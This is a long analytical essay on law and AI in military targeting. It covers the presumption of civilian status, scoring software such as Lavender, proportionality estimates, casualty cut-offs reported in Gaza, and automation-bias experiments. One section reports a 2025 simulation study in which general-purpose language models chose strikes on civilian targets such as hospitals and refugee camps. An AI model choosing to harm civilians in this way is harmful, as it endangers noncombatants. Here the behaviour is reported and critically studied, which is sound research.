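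For years the United States rejected the presumption. In the first edition of its manual, in 2015, the Defense Department denied that customary law contained one and warned that it would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In July 2023 the department announced a revision that recognises a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under the revised text, commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith on the information they have and take feasible precautions to verify the target. A footnote adds that the presumption does not make courtroom rules of evidence apply in combat.

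Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, objected to the change in the same Articles of War series. They point out that the Protocol's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on people because they wanted a rule that soldiers could understand. The rule was meant only to stop soldiers from shooting first and asking questions later. The American text is not limited to cases of doubt, so in their view soldiers must now start by treating everyone as a civilian, which could make them hesitate. They also consider it unsettled whether customary law contains any such presumption.

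Cox complains in a second Articles of War post that the manual does not specify how much evidence overcomes the presumption. He suggests that practitioners ignore the word "presumption" and follow the rest of the guidance.

The presumption of civilian status matters in practice when software scores nearly everyone in a population, though soldiers in a firefight may never notice its effect. A few odd records may be enough to give a man a high score, but under the presumption he starts as a civilian, and gaps in his file are not evidence against him.

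### How much certainty is enough

Michael Schmitt, who welcomed the revision, thinks there should be no single fixed threshold. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), he argues that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept. Time, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the danger to civilians from a mistake also matter. The ICRC's guidance, which he quotes, likewise ties the standard to the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a wrong decision would cause.

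Schmitt gives no figures, but a formula that some philosophers use for criminal trials shows what a sliding scale can permit. If killing a civilian by mistake is four times as bad as leaving a junior fighter alive, an attack is justified only when the chance that the man is a fighter exceeds 80%. If he may instead be a commander about to launch a massacre, and leaving such a commander alive would be three times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake, a chance of just over 25% that he is the commander would justify the attack.

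At 25%, the man is three times as likely to be a civilian as a commander. Nobody could reasonably believe him to be a combatant, so the *Galić* standard would forbid the attack however valuable the commander was. A sliding scale therefore needs a minimum level of certainty. Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman proposed something close to this in 2016. They wanted the manual to presume civilian status whenever most of the evidence indicated that the person was a civilian, or whenever the officer was not "fairly confident" that the person was a lawful target.

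The scale also implies that attackers need more certainty about junior suspects than senior ones, because killing a junior suspect achieves less. Israeli officers described the opposite practice to +972 Magazine, with careful files on senior militants and a check of about 20 seconds for junior ones. The IDF denies that its procedures allow this. If the officers are right, the practice would be unacceptable even under the more permissive approach to doubt.

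### Whether a score of 80 can settle the doubt

Suppose the next man on the officer's list has a score of 80, and the armed force's testing has shown that this means an 80% chance of being a fighter. One in five people with that score is then a civilian. An 80% chance falls well short of near certainty. The 20% chance of killing the wrong man also seems substantial, although the British government has never put a number on "substantial doubt". Schmitt's scale might allow the attack if the man were important and the danger urgent, but a membership score doesn't measure importance or urgency.

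Even where 80% would be enough, relying on that figure can be a mistake, because it is an average over everyone with that score and the officer may be able to find out more about this man. Imagine 1,000 people who score 80, of whom 800 are fighters. The 1,000 include 150 ambulance and rescue workers, whose phones move around at night and near the fighting much as fighters' phones do. Only 15 of these workers are fighters, compared with 785 of the other 850 people. The score is accurate for the group as a whole, but the chance of being a fighter is 10% for an ambulance or rescue worker and 92% for anyone else.

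If the officer can look up the man's occupation, the duty to verify requires it. An officer who does not know what went into the score may not realise that occupation matters, or may assume that the software has already taken it into account. An unexplained score cannot settle doubt, mainly because it does not show what the doubt is about. A score of 80 could reflect doubt about who was carrying the phone, in which case staff should check the phone, or doubt about the man's role in the group, in which case they need evidence of what he does.

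A commander who approves everyone with a score of 80 knows that about 20 of every 100 people approved will be civilians, which an officer looking at one file can overlook. The commander cannot claim to have had no doubt, even without knowing which 20 are civilians.

### Precautions before anyone sees a name

Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage before final approval at which somebody could reduce the chance of attacking a civilian by mistake. Most writing about verification concentrates on the person who gives that approval. Wolf imagines a force that carefully studies a factory and correctly concludes that it is a military objective. To protect the pilots, commanders order the attack from so high that the crew cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby. If the duty covered only the first decision, careless identification could lawfully undo the careful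 study of the factory. The same reasoning applies to a force that reviews each name conscientiously but never checks whether its software picks out the right kind of people.

One objection is that the engineers who choose features have no particular attack in mind. Wolf responds by appealing to the purpose of the rule. He also quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor, which wrote that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". A commander can only do that before an attack. The passage supports Wolf's conclusion for commanders and states, but it does not make the engineer personally responsible.

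How much a state must do to verify a target depends on the meaning of "feasible". States usually define it as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if the benefit to civilians, mainly the number it would save, outweighs the military drawbacks. These include delay, extra staff, risk to troops and legitimate targets escaping. The duty to verify therefore differs from the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which a state can't escape by citing such drawbacks.

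Wolf compares two systems, one in which two in ten of the people listed are civilians and another in which one in 100 are. Engineers could halve the share in both, which would take 100 civilians off the first list and five off the second for every 1,000 people listed. The same delay might be an adequate excuse for not improving the second system but a poor one for not improving the first.

The comparison requires numbers, so Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the system wrongly lists civilians. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack. If the rate is lower, the force can work out what each further precaution would achieve, such as choosing better features, raising the threshold, or giving the work back to analysts if they make fewer mistakes.

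It could also add a human check. Wolf doubts that a reviewer could retrace how software combined a large number of features, especially under time pressure. A reviewer could more realistically judge whether the software's proposal looks right, which requires seeing at least some of the data, or look for evidence that the software has not used.

Wolf's account of feasibility is clear, but it does not specify how much weight each side of the balance should get. He states that the weighing need not follow the proportionality standard, and offers no other. A force that wants more targets can describe every target it might miss as a military loss. The test will restrain such a force only if someone writes down the estimates for both sides of the balance and has to defend them.

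Some states will buy systems they cannot inspect. They can still take Wolf's first precaution, because a force can measure a system's errors by investigating a sample of the people it lists. The force would have to repeat the measurement after each update, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates and lets the force refuse them.

A state that can neither inspect nor test its system cannot weigh the benefits of a further precaution against its burdens, so it has no basis for claiming that the burdens would be greater. Under Wolf's argument, its only defensible options would be to choose another method or to treat the output as no more than a reason to investigate.

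Feasibility also depends on how many staff a government chooses to employ. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and the reaction may lead to a partial reversal of the cuts. These reports do not establish that the cuts caused the deaths.

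An officer whose office has lost staff can feasibly do less. If the duty applied only at the final approval, a government could therefore reduce its legal obligations by dismissing the people who did the checking. On Wolf's view, the dismissals can be examined too.

### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

Armed forces were killing people based on patterns of behaviour before they had software to score whole populations. During the American drone campaign in Pakistan, officials distinguished "personality strikes", on named individuals, from "signature strikes", on people whose names they did not know but whose behaviour matched that of militants. The CIA carried out signature strikes there from about 2008. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported a joke among American officials that when the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks, it thought it had found a training camp.

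The US government never published its list of signatures. In 2013 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller collected the reported ones and compared each with the rules on lawful targets. He thought that some were adequate, such as transporting weapons or handling explosives for an armed group, because people who do these things are taking part in the fighting. He thought that others were inadequate, including being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, or associating with known militants. A strike on an unnamed person can therefore be lawful, for example if the attacker can see him firing a mortar.

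Many real cases are less clear. Schmitt gives the example of a person near a road with digging tools, who may be a farmer or may be on his way to bury a bomb. Video can show the tools and the road but not his intention. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. Its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, had stopped at a building that analysts linked to Islamic State and had loaded containers of water that they took for explosives. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Despite the hours of surveillance, the analysts' whole case depended on what they believed about the first building.

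Software such as Lavender reportedly extends this method from people whom a drone crew is watching to nearly everyone in a territory. It differs by producing names, which can make a proposed strike look more like a personality strike than it is. The officer knows who the man is, but the case for killing him may still be based on his resemblance to others.

The older practice was also easier to criticise, because once reporters had revealed the signatures, Heller could ask what each was evidence of. Nobody can do that with a score whose features are hidden. If "associates with known militants" is an inadequate ground on its own, a state should at least be able to say whether a man would still be on the list without it.

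### A test of language models

Scoring software assesses whether a person belongs to a class of targets. Wolf found few signs that states meant to let AI decide which classes the law allows them to attack. Language models that draft plans could make these two questions harder to separate, because a proposed plan already contains choices about what to strike.

In October 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested how three general-purpose models made such choices. Toby Drinkall, a researcher at Oxford, ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 with each model. In every simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets and five on civilian ones. Drinkall set the simulations in three regions to see whether the setting affected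 the choices.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation contained up to 252 actions, with six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns, so civilian strikes were rare even for LLaMA-3.1. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. The models' choices grew more harmful as the simulated wars went on, with estimated civilian deaths per strike on a dual-use or civilian target rising from about 17 in the first four turns to about 28 in the last five.

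The menu had entries such as "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp", so the models did not have to work out what the targets were. The results therefore measure their willingness to attack civilian targets, not their ability to recognise them. Half of the menu options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. The dual-use figures are also hard to interpret, because striking a railway can be lawful. Still, a staff officer who proposed bombing a refugee camp even once would be removed from the job, and a force planning to use a newer model for this work should run a similar test on it first.

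### The case for searching more data

People do not necessarily do better without software. Analysts get tired and overlook files, and they have killed many civilians by mistake using only maps. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must wrongly list more civilians than people do. Andersin concludes that facial recognition can identify people more accurately and help forces obey the law, though its value depends on the conditions of use. She also wants commanders to understand the technology better and to take enough time to verify its output.

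The law may even come to require such tools. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing also wrote that a commander must direct forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. If a force owns software that would reveal in a minute that a suspect is a nurse, it is hard to argue that the check was not feasible.

Software can search thousands of records, such as hospital payrolls, school enrolment lists and aid agencies' notices of staff movements, for reasons not to attack. Suppose analysts propose 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians. A program that looks for signs of civilian status flags 70 of the civilians and 45 of the fighters. If the force sets aside everyone flagged until staff can investigate further, 885 people remain on the list, and 30 of them are civilians. The civilian share falls from 10% to about 3%.

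Opacity does much less harm when a system warns that a target may be a civilian. An officer who receives an unexplained warning can wait and look again, and a false warning delays an attack on a fighter. The rule on doubt favours the civilian, so evidence too weak to justify an attack can be enough to stop one.

Most of the systems in public accounts search for evidence that someone is a target. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the common assumption that decision support merely helps people decide. They argue from reported Israeli practice that such systems increasingly identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement. A program that helps analysts search more data will improve distinction only if it also looks for evidence that a suspect is a civilian, and if the officer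 sees what it finds.

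## Weighing harm to civilians against military advantage

Even when an officer has good evidence that a man is a fighter, the proportionality rule may forbid bombing the house he is in, because civilians may be inside. To apply the rule, someone has to estimate the harm to civilians and the military advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage. Software can help considerably in estimating the harm and to some extent the advantage, but there is no quantity it can measure to determine what counts as excessive.

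### Two estimates and an evaluation

Civilian harm covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Software can forecast all of these from the number of people in a building, the reach of a blast and the strength of the walls. Investigators who visit the site afterwards can often find out whether the forecast was right.

Models can also estimate harm beyond the explosion itself. Geairon gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Staff without a model know that a blackout would affect hospitals and water pumps, but can say little about how long it would last or how far it would spread. Power companies already use software to predict cascading failures, and similar software could estimate both. The legal rule stays the same but requires more care, because a commander who has seen a forecast of a week without clean water can't later claim that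 nobody expected it. Harm that is hard to measure, such as the long closure of a school that also served as a shelter, is more likely to be left out of the forecast.

Software can estimate less about military advantage than about harm to civilians. It may estimate the probability that a particular bomb will collapse a tunnel, or show how many fighters take orders from a man. How much his death would achieve depends on the attacking commander's plans and on how quickly his group can replace him.

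The treaty sets no ratio for deciding what is excessive. If staff expect an attack to kill eight civilians and destroy a mortar that has been shelling a town, they have no common unit for comparing the deaths with the military advantage. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol accepts that commanders need a fairly wide margin of judgement. A developer could train a model on thousands of past strikes, but it would learn which attacks commanders had approved, and would recommend too many if they had approved too many. Somebody could instead label each strike "excessive" or "not excessive", but they would then be making the judgement that the model was supposed to supply.

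| Part of the assessment | What software can estimate | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian harm | People present, reach of the blast, likely deaths, length of a power cut | Which harms to count, and whether the estimate is good enough for this attack |
| Anticipated advantage | Chance of destroying the target, the target's place in an organisation | How much the attack would contribute to the commander's plan |
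| Whether the harm is excessive | At most, how commanders decided in the past | Whether this much harm is too much for this advantage |

### From population tables to phone signals

The US Joint Staff set out its method of estimating civilian casualties in a 2012 instruction. Staff draw a circle around the aim point, with a radius based on how far the chosen weapon can cause harm. If civilian buildings fall inside it, they try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or another direction of attack. If civilian buildings are still inside the circle, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day and by night.

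Suppose a block of flats has 400 square metres of floor space within reach of the blast. The table gives five people per 100 square metres at night and two by day, and the blast would probably kill or injure 70% of them. The estimate is 14 casualties at night and between five and six by day. Much of the uncertainty comes from the table. If every family has taken in a displaced family of the same size, the night estimate should be 28. The American method also does not cover passers-by nobody knew about, or secondary explosions from sources such as ammunition stored in a cellar.

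Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used phone signals to adjust their population figures. Human Rights Watch describes a map at the army's southern headquarters that divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each according to how many of its residents had left. Officers told journalists that this information influenced what forces could do in an area and which weapons they would use. The system reportedly tracked more than a million phones in a territory of about 2.3 million residents, so anyone who converted phones into people had to assume how many people each phone represented.

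Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains how staff reportedly estimated the number of people in a single building. They compared phone and Wi-Fi use in the surrounding block with its level before the war, and treated the percentage drop as the share of residents who had left. They then assumed that every building in the block had emptied at the same rate. If use had fallen by half, they would count five people in a house that normally held ten.

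This method can go wrong in several ways, many of which make the estimate too low. Suppose a block had 1,000 active phones before the war and half of their owners have left. If 200 of the remaining 500 phones have no power or signal, the system detects 300, and staff conclude that 70% of the residents have gone. They then count the house for ten as holding three people, although the true average is five.

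The starting figure may also be out of date. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found Israeli military data online, apparently published by mistake, with population figures for each of the 620 blocks. The data seemed to be partly for projecting civilian harm, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used them. The figures matched a census about ten years old. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's residents had not been born when that census was taken.

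Some accounts describe a less rough method. People familiar with the Israeli systems told the *Washington Post* that software counted civilians by combining phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. In response to a *New York Times* investigation, the IDF (2025) said that it occasionally relied on neighbourhood evacuation rates and that it also watched targets before strikes when circumstances allowed.

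### An accurate average and a full building

An accurate average can still mislead a force about individual buildings. Suppose a model correctly estimates that an average of 10 people remain in each building in a district. The force applies a limit of 15 people per building, so every building passes. In fact, one building in four shelters 40 people and the rest are empty. If the force bombs 100 of these buildings, the strikes will expose 1,000 people, as the model predicted, but 25 of them will each hit a building with 40 people inside, far above the limit.

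In war, people do gather like this, in basements, with relatives, or in the few houses that still have water. Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so an overestimate at an empty house can't make up for an underestimate at a full one. If a drone could tell the full buildings from the empty ones, the force could cancel 25 strikes and carry out the other 75 without exposing any of the 1,000 people.

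A one-in-four chance of killing 40 people is a different prospect from the certainty of killing 10, although the expected number in the mathematical sense is 10 in both cases. A defender of the model could argue that this number is enough because the treaty refers to harm that "may be expected", but a commander who sees only the average cannot consider the difference. The screen should also show the spread, for example "probably nobody, but a 25% chance of about 40". The duty to take precautions then requires the commander to find out which of these is true, if that is feasible.

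The danger is greater when a force is targeting people, because any building that contains a suspect is occupied. If officers wait until a man's phone shows that he has come home, as they reportedly did with "Where's Daddy?", they are selecting occupied buildings. In this district, every correctly located suspect would be in a building with about 40 people. The average of 10, though accurate for the district as a whole, would understate the number of people in each house attacked by a factor of four.

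Whether Israeli forces could feasibly have looked at each building is disputed. The IDF concedes that in certain phases of the war officers lacked the time or resources for some checks, but maintains that this did not violate the law. Just Security accepts that officers may have lacked time or resources for some strikes, perhaps many, but rejects this as a general excuse. Gaza is only about 25 miles long, and Israeli drones covered all of it around the clock. Israel also had an earlier warning from 2002, when it killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehade in an attack that also killed 14 bystanders. A government commission later concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the army had put adequate resources into examining the expected harm.

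Statistical methods can be more accurate than ordinary intelligence for estimating totals. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed that the figure was 245. Just Security uses this history to argue that statistical methods could sometimes protect civilians, if forces tested them. But a pilot could not have used the production total to determine whether a particular barn contained a tank.

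### Doubt about the target

The examples so far assume that the force has identified the target correctly. Even when a force reasonably believes that a man is a fighter, some doubt usually remains, and this doubt affects both sides of the weighing. The attack brings the anticipated advantage only if he is a fighter, and if he isn't, his death adds to the harm to civilians.

If 100 strikes each kill a suspect and ten civilian relatives or neighbours, and every suspect is a fighter, ten civilians die for each fighter. If only 80 of the suspects are fighters, the strikes kill 80 fighters and 1,020 civilians, or nearly 13 civilians for each fighter. If only 50 are fighters, 21 civilians die for each fighter. In all three cases, the file for each strike would list ten expected civilian deaths. Most of the increase comes from relatives and neighbours killed in strikes that killed no fighter. The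 ratios would therefore change little if the wrongly identified suspects were left out, as a lawyer might argue they should be because their deaths fall under the rule of distinction.

Mistaking other people in the house for fighters also makes an attack look more justified, because it lowers the expected harm to civilians and raises the expected military advantage. If software wrongly marks the suspect's two adult brothers as militants because they phone him often, the estimate of civilian deaths falls from ten to eight and the estimate of fighters killed rises from one to three.

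An officer therefore needs to see the doubt about the target next to the estimate of harm. That doubt is easily lost when separate teams assess the target and estimate the harm, and each passes on only its conclusion. If the target team reports "militant" and the casualty team reports "ten", nobody who receives the reports can work out that together they might mean 13 or 21.

### From graded hamlets to casualty cut-offs

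A commander can also have a good estimate and treat it as the decision. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision support systems may reduce proportionality to a computation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning that the rule requires. In her account, AI speeds up a habit that the US military had already developed over decades of turning difficult judgements into numbers.

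Her history of that habit begins in Vietnam. In 1967, under the Hamlet Evaluation System, American advisers began answering monthly questions about enemy activity and government control in thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets. A computer turned their answers into grades that commanders could map and add up. The advisers often had to guess, and some had reason to report progress, but the grades didn't show whether an answer came from knowledge, guesswork or wishful thinking. Critics later named the underlying mistake the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara. People commit it when they concentrate on what they can measure and treat everything else as unimportant.

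Estimates of what American officials called "collateral damage" at first dealt mainly with infrastructure and later with civilian deaths. In the 1990s the doctrine of network-centric warfare linked sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could decide faster. After 2001 American staff used software informally called Bugsplat to predict the harm from a bomb. They also used non-combatant casualty cut-off values, which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval.

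US forces reportedly used a figure of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the values varied with the target and the setting. According to +972 Magazine, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, recalled that a low-level enemy commander typically had a value of zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey believes they still influence how American and allied forces think.

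Her objection is partly psychological. People who see a number early tend to keep their later judgements close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An officer who works every day with a limit of 15 deaths may come to feel that 12 is low.

She also objects that a limit distracts officers from precautions, which should come before any weighing. Suppose staff expect 12 civilian deaths if they bomb a house tonight, and two if they wait until most of the family has gone out in the morning. Article 57 requires them to wait if they feasibly can, even if 12 deaths would not be excessive. An officer who checks only whether 12 is below a limit of 15 will not consider waiting.

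The history supports Dorsey less well than the psychology does. The Hamlet Evaluation System measured control of territory, not harm to civilians, and it failed largely because its data were poor. Its failure gives no reason to think that commanders in Vietnam would have killed more villagers if they had been required to estimate casualties before each attack, and they might well have killed fewer.

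### What a cut-off decides

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, has replied that cut-off values determined who had to approve a strike and were never meant to determine how much harm the law allowed. A commander still had to find that the harm from a strike below the value would not be excessive, and a superior could approve or refuse a strike above it.

On this account, a low value protects civilians. If the value is zero, an attack that staff expect to kill even one civilian goes for approval to a more senior officer, who usually has more legal advice and less personal investment in the target. If the value is 20, a junior officer alone can approve an attack expected to kill 12 civilians. Raising the value does not change the law, but it removes senior review from many of the strikes that most need it.

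Explicit estimates also allow investigators to check predictions against results. If staff predicted an average of three deaths per strike across 100 strikes and investigators later find an average of six, the force knows that its method gives half the true figure and can correct it or stop using it. Nobody can test a commander's feeling that the harm would be "limited" in this way. Dorsey accepts much of this, since she wants armed forces to compare expected harm with actual harm after attacks and learn from the difference.

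A force's own records could show whether its officers treat a cut-off as an approval level or as an allowance. Officers are probably still weighing each strike if they sometimes refuse ones below the cut-off, and have probably stopped if they approve them all. If the cut-off is 15, many estimates of 14 and 15 but hardly any of 16 would also suggest that staff were adjusting the numbers to avoid having to ask for approval.

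### The limits reported in Gaza

Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that a preset limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths applied to every suspected junior militant, whatever his importance, and that nobody weighed the individual case. B., one of these officers, recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again. The limits were much higher for senior commanders. B. said that officers knew a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023 would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said that the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade.

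The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the *New York Times* investigation, which drew on other interviews. The *Times* reported that the army also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. The army tightened the rules from November 2023, partly by halving the number of civilians officers could put at risk in some strikes.

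| Force and target | Reported number of civilians | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Osama bin Laden | 30 | Gersten, quoted by +972 Magazine |
| United States, low-level commander | Typically 0 | Gersten, quoted by +972 Magazine |
| Israel in 2014, high-level militant | 1 | Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, in the Washington Post |
| Israel from October 2023, junior suspect | 15 or 20, and 5 for a time | Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine |
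| Israel from October 2023, senior commander | More than 100, and about 300 in one case | Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine |

The figures are not strictly comparable because some are approval levels and others are numbers that officers remembered expecting or being allowed in a particular attack.

The IDF denies that it gave officers sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It says its thresholds only determine which level of command must approve an attack, and that every commander must still assess proportionality for every strike. It also denies approving any attack solely to kill one Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It does acknowledge striking senior figures, at the risk of multiple casualties, when they were operating with other militants from important military sites. In its earlier reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF said that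 it does not assess harm and advantage by category when approving individual strikes.

Some of the testimony fits the IDF's description. A., another of the magazine's sources, said officers could bomb a junior militant with 20 civilian deaths "even without special permission", which is consistent with a threshold above which strikes need such permission. But he added that in practice the principle of proportionality did not exist. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone weighed civilian harm against military advantage for strikes below the threshold.

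B.'s memory of the week when the number was five is harder to fit with the official account. If a whole family was at home, he said, "we couldn't bomb it". If the number had only set the point at which officers needed a superior's approval, they could have referred such a case upward. Perhaps superiors always refused, or nobody had time to ask. Either way, the staff seem to have treated the number as the answer to whether they could strike. In +972 Magazine's *We killed a little boy, but it was within the rules*, former intelligence soldiers described something similar in earlier operations. They said their superiors had told them that the army could kill a certain number of non-combatants, and that an attack could be approved in advance as long as it stayed within that number.

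A fixed allowance for all junior suspects is difficult to reconcile with the proportionality rule, whatever the number. Killing a man who is about to fire a rocket brings a different advantage from killing one who has not reported for duty in months, so the same 15 deaths can't be acceptable for both simply because they share a rank. Such an allowance also does little to limit total deaths. Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 people. If the army had attacked them all and killed 15 civilians each time, it would have killed 555,000 civilians, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population, without exceeding the allowance. Far fewer were killed, but the calculation shows how much depended on the daily limit that the army reportedly removed. As the IDF points out, the law sets no limit on the total because it judges attacks one by one.

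To apply a limit on civilian deaths, officers also need a reliable count of the people at risk. Fortune (2024), summarising the magazine's findings, reports that some of the systems were often wrong about how many other people were in a building. B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" because they couldn't tell who was at home. The IDF says its methods have been highly accurate, but its statement gives no figures. According to Just Security, the army rarely tried to count the civilians killed in a strike, even when it reviewed the attack. Without such counts, it could not have known how accurate its estimates were.

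### The options on the screen

Taylor Woodcock, a scholar of international law, distinguishes software that advises whether an attack is proportionate from software that only supplies information for the decision, and she considers the first kind unfit for its purpose. Proportionality requires a value judgement in a particular context, whereas a model matches the case to statistical patterns in its training data. This contrast is slightly overstated, since people also reason from past cases, and Dorsey wants officers to train on them. But an officer can notice that something new matters, for instance that a power station now supplies the only working hospital, and can explain why it changed the decision.

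Woodcock argues that even software that only supplies information can direct a commander's reasoning, because it has already selected what the commander will think about. She uses the term "choice architecture" for the way a system presents options and so influences which one people pick.

Suppose an officer's screen shows three ways to attack a house tonight. Staff expect a large bomb to kill 30 civilians, a medium bomb to kill 12, and a small missile to kill about five, but the missile has only a 40% chance of killing the target. The medium bomb looks like a reasonable compromise among these three, but it would look much worse if the software had also listed the option of waiting until the target drives off alone in the morning. The officer could therefore choose badly even if every figure on the screen were correct.

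Designers may leave out an option such as waiting without meaning to influence anyone. Maven, for example, ranks weapons partly by time to strike, and a list sorted that way will put waiting last, if it includes it. Woodcock also warns that armed forces use these systems to smooth over points of friction in human judgement. Some of that friction is useful, because an officer who has to telephone a lawyer or ask for another drone pass has time to reconsider.

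Woodcock thinks commanders need a basic grasp of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced a particular output, and a justification for how they used it, but they don't need to understand every technical detail. For the officer with three options, the explanation would have to cover what the software left out. The designers could also let the officer change the assumptions, for example by entering 40 people instead of the average of 10 to see how the estimate changes. They could always list waiting and not attacking as options. They could also have the officer write down what the attack would achieve before the casualty limit appears, which might make it harder to start from the limit and work backwards.

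## What human reviewers do with machine recommendations

An officer may approve whatever the software recommends, even when the screen lists every option and every uncertainty. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Legal writers have worried mostly about automation bias, and until recently they had little evidence from soldiers.

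### Two earlier experiments

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants were told when the robot was introduced that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

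When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time and went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire 61.9% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but only 53.8% of their answers were right after the robot disagreed. They were, however, more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. If they had given up both at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%.

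Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed with it also became about 16% more confident, although the robot's agreement was random and so gave no evidence that they were right. An officer who already suspects a man and then sees a high score could become more confident in the same way.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce military procedure. Participants could not look at the symbol again and did not learn during the task whether they had been right. An officer who has only a score of 87 and seldom learns who died is in much the same position.

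Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task whose answers people could check. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A one-hour introduction to AI might therefore make army officers trust it too much.

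### Cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 young civilians from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials with good advice. For trials with bad advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

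They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was a much more common mistake than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because they counted anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials suggests this included people whose first answer was already right. The AI's advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, so the 229 reported rejections of correct advice would mean cadets ignored good advice nearly nine times in ten.

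Aversion to machine recommendations can still kill people. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case in which a crew under extreme stress overrode correct output from the ship's combat system. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

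An Australian experiment found neither kind of mistake. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 trainee officers watch short videos as if through the sight of a remotely controlled gun. A stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

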